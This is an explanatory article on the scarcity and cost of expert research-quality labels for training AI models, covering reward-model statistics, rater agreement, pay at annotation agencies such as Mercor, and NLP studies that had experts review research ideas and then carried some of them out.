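# The scarcity and cost of expert judgements of research quality

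## What an expert label is and how its worth is measured

In reinforcement learning, developers score many of a language model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A computer can score some kinds of work. For example, a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof, and a test suite can check a program. But research usually needs a score from a person who knows the field. A research-quality label is such a person's recorded judgement of a proposal, paper or argument. Few people can give these labels, their time is expensive, and they often disagree. The cost of a label and how much a model can learn from it therefore limit how far developers can train AI systems to do better research.

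### Where automatic checks run out

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that automatic scoring applies only where a checker can verify outputs objectively, and that even there it usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

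Research ideas lack even the narrow check. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher, and they note in *TIGER* that no single test of correctness captures what a researcher prefers. A judge has to understand the proposed contribution and how it relates to earlier work, which takes time. AI safety proposals are particularly hard to judge because, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) observe in *TASTE*, the work often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet.

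In machine learning, carrying out the research can partly replace asking experts to judge it. But *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating one candidate can take days of computing time, and an AI agent can propose far more candidates than it can run. Some judgement is also still needed after an experiment has been run. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models propose 415 small experiments and set in advance a threshold that each result should pass. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed, yet all three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Passing depended partly on the threshold the proposer had chosen, and Kanke still needed a panel of AI models to rate the research value of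 each experiment.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A model in training produces far more outputs than any group of experts could grade. Developers therefore collect a limited number of labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as the experts would. The labels are often pairwise comparisons, in which an expert says which of two outputs is better. Liu and colleagues remark that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

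The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the reward model scores proposal A at 1.2 and proposal B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an expert will choose A 69% of the time. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's actual choice, so it is 0.37 if the expert chose A and 1.17 if the expert chose B. Training then raises the chosen proposal's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the expert didn't make (0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the second). A mistaken label often contradicts the model's prediction, so it can change the scores more than a correct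 label does.

Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The same formula can rank real proposals without a neural network. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) fits one Bradley–Terry strength per proposal and counts a tie as half a win for each side. To build a reward model, developers usually replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. The model can then score proposals that no expert has seen.

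Ratings can be converted into comparisons. In the study by Gu and colleagues, two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, with five ideas for each research request. Five ratings imply up to ten comparisons, fewer if there are ties. These comparisons are not independent, because one careless rating makes four of the ten unreliable.

### Agreement rate, kappa and intraclass correlation

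When there is no answer key, the usual way to assess labels is to have two experts judge the same items separately. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which they prefer the same output. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so a rate of 50% is no better than chance.

Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In comparisons where each rater picks the first output as often as the second, chance agreement is one half and kappa is 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.5.

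Kappa depends on how evenly the verdicts are split. Two reviewers who each reject nine papers in ten at random agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is zero. If they agreed 90% of the time, their kappa would be only 0.44, while the same agreement rate on balanced comparisons would give 0.8. For this reason, some researchers distrust kappa as a measure of journal reviewing. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that an alternative statistic shows reviewers to be more reliable than Cohen's kappa, the standard version, suggests. People building a set of comparisons can avoid most of this problem by shuffling which output comes first, so that the two verdicts are about equally common.

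Reviewers of papers and grants mostly give scores or recommendations, and studies of them often report an intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that lies between items rather than between reviewers of the same item. If true differences between papers contribute a variance of 1 and differences between reviewers a variance of 2, the intraclass correlation is 1/3. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) compares several versions of the measure. A reviewer who marks every paper one point too low reduces "absolute agreement" but does not affect "consistency". This harshness also cancels out when one person compares two papers.

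Kappa and the intraclass correlation (ICC) can differ for the same set of reviews. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, for example, gives a kappa of 0.11 and an ICC of 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve and reviewers are equally reliable, the ICC can be roughly converted to an agreement rate: two reviewers will order a random pair of papers the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ICC)/π. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found a mean of 0.34 for the ICC and related coefficients, which converts to an agreement rate of about 61% and a kappa of 0.22.

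### What disagreement costs

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p = q² + (1 − q)²

Doubling the agreement rate p and subtracting one gives 2p − 1 = 4q² − 4q + 1 = (2q − 1)², which is kappa for balanced comparisons. With q = 0.8, the agreement rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and kappa is 0.36, so experts who agree on only 68% of pairs may each be right on 80% of them.

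Errors increase the number of labels a buyer needs. If a label counts as +1 when it favours the better output and −1 when it favours the worse, its average is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that it favours the better one. Errors therefore multiply the signal by 2q − 1. The random scatter in an average of n labels falls only as 1/√n, so recovering the lost precision takes about 1/(2q − 1)² times as many labels, which equals 1/kappa.

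| Chance that each rater is right | Agreement rate | Kappa | Labels needed to match one error-free label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 |

The number of labels needed rises steeply as agreement falls toward chance. Raising agreement from 55% to 60% halves that number, while raising it from 80% to 90% cuts it by only a quarter.

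*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor formally. It studies a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and assumes that each label is flipped with a known probability ε. The corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would if the labels were clean, which equals 1/kappa when ε = 1 − q. The proof covers a simple class of models, but the paper also applies the correction to reward models and tests it there. With 40% of the labels flipped in a set of 10,000 comparisons of film reviews, an ordinary reward model led to a mean reward of 0.78 and the corrected version to 0.94, against 0.99 with clean labels. By the formula, those 10,000 labels carried as much information as about 400 clean ones. That was evidently almost enough to learn to tell positive reviews from negative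 ones, which is much easier than learning to judge the promise of a research proposal.

For training, it is usually better to have experts judge new pairs than to have several experts judge the same pair. Three raters with q = 0.8, voting by majority, are right 90% of the time, and their joint verdict is worth about 0.63 error-free labels. The same three judgements spread over three different pairs are worth 1.08. Repeated judgements make sense when each single answer has to be trustworthy, as in a test set.

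Raters also differ in skill. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) models a crowd of workers answering yes-or-no questions and shows that the number of repeats needed per question grows as the inverse of the crowd's quality. Quality is defined as the average of (2q − 1)² over the workers, where q is a worker's probability of answering correctly. If all workers are identical, this equals kappa. If half the workers are always right and half guess, kappa is 0.25 but quality is 0.5, so a buyer who works out whom to trust needs half as many labels as an estimate based on kappa would give.

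How many labels are enough is still unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the gain from optimizing against a reward model grows at best as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this upper limit by about 40%. Noisy labels reduce only the constant in the guaranteed gain and leave the shape of the law unchanged. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, because the early labels produce most of the gain. However, the experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters, so the curve for real experts may differ.

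### When there is no single right answer

The derivation's weakest assumption, when applied to research, is that every disagreement is somebody's mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, since two reasonable annotators may disagree. Two experts with firm but different standards might also agree 68% of the time without either making an error. More labels would then give a more precise estimate of their average taste, but the reward model would still fail to match both of them. Showing an expert the same pair again some weeks later is one way to distinguish the cases, because a careless rater will often reverse the choice and one with firm standards will not.

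Gu and colleagues provide a rough test. They trained a separate reward model on each of two researchers' ratings and checked how often each model ranked pairs of unseen ideas the same way as each researcher. The model trained on the first researcher's ratings agreed with that researcher on 76.6% of pairs, and the model trained on the second's ratings agreed with the first researcher on 74.7%. For agreement with the second researcher, the figures were 80.0% for the researcher's own model and 74.6% for the other. Models trained on ratings by AI systems agreed with the researchers on only 46% to 67% of pairs. So the two researchers shared most of what a reward model could learn from their ratings, and an AI judge was a poor substitute for either. But there were only two researchers, and the ideas ranged from physics to law, far more fields than two people could judge as experts. Some of the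 overlap may come from similar reactions to how the ideas were written.

The assumption of independent errors can also fail. If two reviewers both overrate papers because the writing is polished, they agree more often, but their labels are no more accurate. A high kappa is evidence that experts share a standard, but showing that the standard is good requires other evidence, such as the outcome of the research.

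Difficulty also varies from pair to pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin-flips even for experts, kappa is 0.5 and the buyer needs twice as many labels as with error-free raters, as the formula predicts. But buying repeat labels for the coin-flips would waste money, and a buyer who could identify them beforehand would need only half the labels. Active learning, in which the current model helps choose the pairs that people label, is meant to exploit such differences in difficulty.

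### The price of a usable label

Projects often discard labels, for example those about which the expert felt unsure. A usable label is one that survives the project's quality filters, and its cost is

cost per usable label = expert hours × hourly price ÷ labels that survive filtering.

In an invented example, ten experts each work six hours at $150 an hour and together produce 300 comparisons. This costs $9,000, or $30 a comparison. If 90 comparisons survive the filters, each usable label costs $100. If those labels have a kappa of 0.36, the buyer pays about $280 for the information in one error-free label. Filtering nearly always raises the price per usable label, but it may still be worthwhile if the surviving labels are much more reliable.

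The hourly price in the formula is what the client pays, and the expert may receive much less. An agency might pay a chemist $90 an hour and bill the client $150, keeping the rest for recruitment, checking and profit. The client then has to budget for $150 an hour, although the chemist decides whether to take the job based on the $90. A laboratory that uses its own staff may receive no invoice, but those staff have less time for their other work.

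A shortage of experts is a different problem from a high hourly rate, because more money buys more hours only as long as qualified people are willing to sell them. Suppose only fifty people can judge proposals in some narrow subfield, and each can spare four hours a month. That is 200 hours, or 1,000 comparisons at twelve minutes each, and with a kappa of 0.36 they provide about as much information as 360 error-free ones. Higher pay might persuade some of the fifty to work more hours, but it cannot quickly train more experts. Higher pay also does not reliably improve judgement. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Mason and Watts in which better-paid crowd workers answered faster but no more accurately, though it is unclear whether that holds for specialists. With a small pool, unlike an anonymous crowd, the buyer can track each expert's record and send the hardest comparisons to the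 people who have judged best.

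## Mercor and its rivals: the market for PhD-level annotators

AI developers buy much of their expert labour through agencies, which find the experts, run the projects and bill for the hours. Three 19-year-olds from the San Francisco area founded Mercor, one of the largest agencies, in 2023. Investors put $750 million into it in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Little of the work journalists have described involves judging research, but the agencies' rates are the best public guide to what an hour of a PhD's time costs an AI developer.

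### From general raters to specialists

Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write model answers and grade ChatGPT's own, which helped it learn to hold a conversation. Dzieza (2026), who interviewed more than 30 workers in the trade for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, reports that demand changed around the start of 2025. Developers had found that this kind of grading produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because code can be tested automatically. In fields without such tests, developers began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

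Mercor started as a recruitment firm that used AI interviews to match engineers with technology companies. Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT's expertise is now valued at $10 billion* describes how it built a large network of specialists along the way, and AI companies wanted access to them. Kim's report for venture investors, *Mercor* (2026), argues that ordinary recruiters take months to find such people, while older labelling firms offer volume without expertise. In *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy* (2025), Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody lists developing taste and deciding what should be done among the things AI still struggles with. A research-quality label records much the same kind of judgement.

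Mercor's rivals came to the market by different routes. Scale AI and Surge AI were already labelling companies. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, at a valuation of $29 billion, and some of Scale's other customers then worried about its neutrality and their data. By October, Mercor's revenue had quadrupled, Mint reports. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, previously a job site for college graduates, increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. Bianet (2026), a Turkish news site, also lists micro1 among the platforms that supply specialists. Prolific, a British platform, now counts experts as 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

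Mercor's "run rate" of $3 billion in November 2026 is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) gives sales of $250 million for the latest month. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts actual billings for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 70% more than in all of 2025. These amounts include the contractors' pay, which accounts for most of the money.

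### How an order becomes a label

About half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, and Dzieza reports that single contracts can run to eight figures. A buyer may want a particular kind of item, such as tasks its current model fails. Contractors usually know the project only by a codename and the buyer only as "the client".

**Recruitment.** Agencies advertise on LinkedIn and write to people directly. Mercor also pays $250 for a successful referral (Bindley, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*). In January 2026, Handshake emailed the mathematics department of the number theorist Michael Harris, seeking senior researchers to help train a model to read and summarise scientific papers. Harris (2026) reprints the offer in *Boston Review*. It asked for about ten hours a week, starting within days.

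Mercor applicants are interviewed on camera by an AI that bases its questions on their résumés. When Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, described one of her cases, the AI asked for more detail about a parent, much as a supervisor might. She was working on her first tasks two weeks later, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*. A small percentage of applicants must also share their screens and show their work.

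New Mercor contractors sign a confidentiality agreement, go through a background check and install time-tracking software. The terms can put academics off. Laura Kittel, an academic whom Bindley interviewed, read her contract as granting rights to her past and future papers, and Mercor refused to amend it. Mercor says the clause covers only material that a worker chooses to use in the project.

Some contractors write questions, ideal answers or rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Others grade a model's answers against a rubric. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows Alice Chiao, who once taught emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions from her own practice, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a physician, and looks for misleading, alarmist or unsafe answers. Mercor's experts consult others in their field before writing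 their rubrics.

Rubrics reduce the expert time needed to grade answers. Once a doctor has written that an answer about a child's fever must explain when to seek urgent care, a cheaper rater or another model can check thousands of answers for that requirement. The method works when an expert can list the requirements in advance. It's less suited to research, where a proposal may be good for a reason that nobody thought to list.

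The agency has other contractors check finished work. On Kozak's project, one team writes the tasks, a second reviews the model's answers and a third adds information for training. Her team has 40 people, and she thinks hundreds work on the project.

Most contractors earn an hourly rate, and Mercor pays weekly. Some projects set a target time for each task or pay for only a fixed number of hours.

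### Hourly pay by field

Recruiters advertise maximum rates, which few people may receive, while agencies prefer to quote averages. Journalists sometimes learn what an individual earned. The figures for scientists come from advertisements, from workers interviewed for The Nation's *How Silicon Valley Is Turning Scientists Into Exploited Gig Workers*, and from an OpenAI project described in Palazzolo's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*. For comparison, Horgan's (2026) *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* reprints an email in which Mercor sought generalists with no particular credential. Mercor's averages come from its website and from *the horizon of expertise*, a post by Felicis, one of its investors.

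| Who | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | Advertised rate | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Senior mathematician | 185–400 | Advertised range | January 2026 | Harris |
| Doctoral student in applied mathematics | About 90 | One worker's pay | 2026 | The Nation |
| Biology PhDs and other experts | 100 | Reported project rate | Probably late 2024 or early 2025 | Palazzolo |
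| Civil rights lawyer | Up to 400 | Advertised maximum | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | Up to 250 | Advertised maximum | January 2026 | Bindley |
| Software engineer | Up to 120 | Advertised maximum | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Generalist | 40–70 | Range for most contracts | November 2026 | Horgan |
| All Mercor experts | 85 | Average | October 2025 | Felicis |
| All Mercor experts | More than 95 | Average | Mid-2026 | Mercor |

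None of these sources gives a separate rate for chemists or earth scientists. A doctorate doesn't guarantee a high rate. In *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, Vermes describes a recent Ivy League PhD whom Mercor offered $55 an hour, which is within the range for generalists.

The table gives some evidence that scientists cost less than doctors. The doctoral student and the physicist earn less than the dermatologist's maximum, but Handshake offered senior mathematicians well above it. The OpenAI project also covered medicine and law, apparently at the same $100 an hour as biology. Seniority may therefore matter as much as field, and comparing an advertised maximum with one student's actual pay can't separate the two.

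Where scientists are cheaper than doctors, it is probably because they have fewer other offers. A doctor can usually find extra paid work at a hospital. Melania Poonacha, a San Francisco doctor mentioned in El Cronista, works 50 to 60 hours a week on hospital night shifts and about ten more for Mercor on her days off. By contrast, all the researchers interviewed by The Nation said they had turned to gig work because cuts in US federal funding had made jobs in their fields scarce. The article is an opinion piece, and people who found good jobs would not have been among those interviewed, but the explanation is plausible. More than 10,000 federal workers with science and engineering PhDs left the government in 2025.

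The same reasoning predicts high prices for scientists whom other employers want. First-year pay at quantitative trading firms for PhDs in machine learning and related fields typically runs from $450,000 to $650,000, according to The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, that is $225 to $325 an hour, and the upper end exceeds the dermatologist's maximum. So a developer who wants experts to judge machine-learning research needs some of the most expensive scientists on the market.

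### From the expert's wage to the client's bill

The OpenAI project shows what a single expert answer can cost. According to Palazzolo, the company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour, and each question took about two hours:

$100 × 2 hours = $200 per question.

One question asked biologists to summarise laboratory methods for measuring the effects of many DNA variants on gene activity, then recommend one for testing thousands of variants on a budget of under $50,000. Someone could check the summary against the literature, but the recommendation is a judgement about which experiment is worth running, which makes it much closer to a research-quality label. Each answer was only one expert's opinion, though, and the $200 did not cover a second expert, whose answer could have shown whether others would choose the same method.

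The $200 also covers only wages. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays a Bloomberg report from July 2026, puts the contractors' share of Mercor's billings at 60–70%. On that basis an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the client between

$100 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $143 and $100 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $167 an hour.

A two-hour answer bought through such an agency would then cost $286 to $333. The physicist paid $170 an hour would cost the buyer $243 to $283 an hour, and a mathematician at the top of Handshake's range would cost $571 to $667 an hour if Handshake kept a similar share.

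Other figures roughly confirm the contractors' share. Mercor paid out more than $4 million a day in mid-2026, which is about $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of its $2 billion run rate at the time. This share is an average over the whole company, and the margin on a single project could be different. It also includes pay for everyone on a project, including reviewers. If each two-hour answer needs another half hour from a reviewer on the same pay, wages rise to $250 and the client's bill rises to between $357 and $417.

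### How working conditions affect the labels

Many contractors are happy with the work. One said in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) that they would never again earn as much. Kozak earns as much in 20 hours of AI training as in 40 hours of social work, and Chiao sees her role as making sure medical answers are safe. Complaints come mostly from writers, designers and other professionals whose usual work has become scarce, with fewer from scientists. But the practices behind these complaints could also lower the quality of research labels.

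Projects can stop without warning. Katya, a writer, joined her first Mercor project two days before it was paused, and the client soon cancelled it. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that it had lost a two-year project. When a team breaks up, the buyer loses people who have learned how to apply the guidelines, along with each rater's record and the chance to retest the same people.

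Pay can also fall. In November 2025 Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and invited the workers to a new one at $16, which turned out to be the same job. Katya earned $8 an hour less on her third project than on a nearly identical earlier one, although the tasks were harder. The people with the best alternatives are likely to leave first after a pay cut. Among scientists, they may also be the best judges, in which case the quality of the labels would fall even if those who stayed worked as carefully as before.

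Tighter time limits can reduce accuracy. A retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed saw the target time for one task drop from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Suppose a buyer made the same proportional cut for pairwise comparisons, and the raters' chance of being right fell from 80% to 70%. The buyer would then need 6.3 labels instead of 2.8 to match one error-free label, which would cancel almost all the saving.

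The doctoral student in The Nation's article was paid differently for solving competition-style mathematics problems. The company paid for at most two and a half hours per question, or about $225, and nothing if the answer was wrong or incomplete. A correct answer that took four hours therefore earned about $56 an hour. Payment by result makes some sense when there is a known right answer. For research proposals, the agency could only compare a rater's verdict with a reviewer's. The rater would then have a reason to guess what the reviewer thinks, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy.

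Tracked hours also understate the time an expert label takes, because annotators do some of the work unpaid. The tracking software can mark time as unproductive, and it pings workers who haven't typed for a few minutes, but judging a proposal is mostly reading and thinking. Chris, a television producer, switched the tracker off while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he went over the target time. A recent engineering PhD from MIT told The Nation that she too had worked many unpaid hours, so her real hourly rate was well below the advertised one.

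Agencies defend the software as a way to track hours and enforce their bans on contractors using AI. A Mercor spokeswoman told Bindley that the company had caught some workers using AI to critique AI. When the retail expert's time ran short, she asked two chatbots for help with her prompts and a third to make the result sound more human. AI ratings were a poor substitute for the researchers' own in the study by Gu and colleagues, so an expert's label that really comes from a chatbot may be worth very little. If a fifth of the labels in a project were no better than coin-flips and the rest were right 80% of the time, the buyer would need 56% more labels than if all were genuine. The harm could be greater still, because contractors who consult the same chatbot will share its mistakes, and buying more of their labels won't remove them.

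Security also matters, especially if annotators are judging a company's own unpublished proposals. A breach at Mercor in March 2026 exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers, and Meta suspended its projects there indefinitely. Mercor described the effect on customer and contractor data as "very limited", and OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers.

### How scarce the experts are

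Mercor says on its website that human expertise, rather than computing power, is the bottleneck in automating work. In PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Mercor sells expert time, so it has an interest in both claims, and its other figures suggest that professionals in general are plentiful.

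Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network, and about 30,000 of them, or 0.6%, work on its platform in a given week. Scale AI's *Expert AI Training Data* advertises "millions of experts" in more than 370 fields. These totals can't be added together, because one person may work for several agencies, as at least one lawyer Bindley interviewed does. People who join the pool also may not get work straight away, according to the email to Horgan.

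Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of its talent pool. If the five million are that pool, 50,000 to 100,000 people have been accepted, which fits with 30,000 working in a week. Any agency with far more applicants than jobs has to turn most of them away, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the standard is high. Some PhD holders on Reddit complain that they see no pattern in who gets in. An interview can also test knowledge much more easily than the ability to tell a promising research idea from a weak one.

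Mercor's pay rates also suggest that there is no general shortage of experts. In October 2025 the company paid out about $1.5 million a day at an average of $85 an hour, or roughly 17,600 hours of work a day. By mid-2026 it was paying $4 million a day at about $95 an hour, or 42,100 hours. It was buying about 2.4 times as many hours, while average pay had risen only 12%. The mix of jobs may have shifted, but a general shortage should have pushed pay up much faster. Contractors often have too little to do. Victoria, a communications specialist whom Bianet interviewed, went from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks after her project's workforce tripled.

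Experts in narrow subfields appear to be scarcer. If Mercor's 30,000 weekly workers were spread evenly over 300 fields, each field would have 100 people. But biology would count as one field, and a plant ecologist could not have answered OpenAI's question about regulatory DNA with much authority. Handshake's email to Harris's department suggests a real shortage at this level. The company has a large network of graduates, yet it wrote to senior number theorists with a few days' notice, offering up to $400 an hour, which it would hardly need to do if it already had enough of them. The numbers are smaller still in AI safety, where Baig, Joren and Benton had ten researchers rate the proposals in TASTE.

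## Paid reviews of research ideas: the NLP study

Natural language processing (NLP), the study of human language by computer, has far more researchers than AI safety, so expert opinions should be easier to buy there. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 104 NLP researchers to write research ideas or review them. A year later the same group paid researchers to carry out some of the ideas, and paid others to review the results. The two studies show how much an expert's opinion of an idea costs, and they let us check whether that opinion holds up after the idea is tested.

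### How the idea study worked

Si and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could propose research ideas as good as an expert's. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means wording and structuring requests so that a language model answers better. Prompting experiments need little computing power, so other people could test the ideas later.

Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal within ten days, on one of seven topics such as coding, factual accuracy or social bias. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on each proposal. Each earned $300, with $1,000 bonuses for the five best-rated ideas.

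For every human proposal, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-2024 model, wrote one on the same topic. The system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic (only about 200 of them distinct) and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw two sets of 49 AI ideas, one ranked highest by the system and the other picked by hand from its output by Si. Seventeen ideas were in both sets, so together with the 49 human ideas there were 130 different ideas.

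A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, expert judges then correctly identified whether an idea came from an AI or a human half the time, which is no better than chance.

Seventy-nine researchers, including 24 of the idea writers, wrote 298 reviews. Each idea had two to four reviewers, and nobody reviewed their own. Reviewers scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for each score.

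Finding these people took some effort even in a large field. The team advertised on X and in a Slack group of 1,426 NLP researchers, and handed out name cards at a conference while wearing T-shirts with a sign-up link. Participants needed at least one paper at a major AI venue.

### The price of a review and of a comparison

Reviewers earned $25 per review and took 31.7 minutes on average, or $47 an hour. That is about half Mercor's average rate, so some probably took part out of interest as well as for the money. The 298 reviews cost $7,450 and took 157 hours in total.

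The cheapest way to compare two ideas is to pay one person to review both, which costs 2 × $25 = $50. Using all the reviews of both ideas costs more, because the study collected 298 reviews of 130 ideas, an average of about 2.3 per idea.

| What the buyer gets | Expert time | Reviewers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| One review of one idea | 32 minutes | $25 |
| Two ideas compared by one reviewer | 63 minutes | $50 |
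| All reviews of one idea | 73 minutes | $57 |
| Two ideas compared using all their reviews | 145 minutes | $115 |

Reusing each review in several comparisons lowers the price per comparison. A reviewer who scores four ideas for $100 provides six comparisons, at about $17 each. Pairing all 130 scored ideas gives 8,385 comparisons at 89 cents each, but they contain no more information than the 298 reviews they come from.

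### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement between reviewers, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. Agreement averaged 56.1% over 20 splits, where chance is 50%. Reviewers of finished conference papers reach 66% to 72% on the same measure.

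If 56.1% is treated as an agreement rate on balanced comparisons, kappa is 0.12, and matching one error-free label takes about eight labels. These would take nearly nine hours of expert time and cost roughly $410 at $50 a comparison.

This estimate could be well off in either direction. The top and bottom quarters should be easier to tell apart than two typical ideas, so ordinary pairs would cost more. The two quarters contain only about 65 ideas, which gives the agreement rate a standard error of around 6 percentage points. An error-free comparison would cost about $210 if the true rate were 62%, but no number of reviews would be enough if it were 50%.

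The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. Si and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet evaluate ideas reliably, but the gap between the two figures amounts to about two ideas. When the same AI judge compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, both presented as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Its low agreement with reviewers on the new ideas may therefore be partly due to the reviews themselves, since no judge can often agree with scores that hardly agree with each other.

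### What the reviewers preferred in 2024

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and this finding attracted attention at the time. The system's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, although the AI ideas that Si had picked by hand scored 5.34.

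The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submissions in about the top 43% of their past ideas. A later survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), describes the result as a comparison of two particular ways of producing and selecting ideas, because the AI system sampled widely while each human contributed a single idea.

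The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). A reward model trained on the overall scores would therefore mostly reward proposals that sound new and exciting.

### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas would score as well once someone had done the research. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method.

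Sixty-six people signed on and 43 finished their projects, 19 based on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. Almost all the dropouts left for personal reasons. The projects took 103 hours on average, with 113 for the human ideas and 94 for the AI ones. Participants earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and could publish the work as their own. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code, earning $50 per review and spending 52.5 minutes on each.

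The table compares these scores with those the same 43 ideas had received as proposals.

| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas scored higher at first and lower at the end, but the final difference is not statistically significant when each project counts once. So the study gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

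Chance may explain part of the change. Before execution, these 24 AI ideas had scored about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than AI ideas in general, while the 19 human ideas had scored about a quarter of a point lower than human ideas in general. If both differences were due to chance, they would account for up to 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, leaving at least one point unexplained.

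### Why the scores changed

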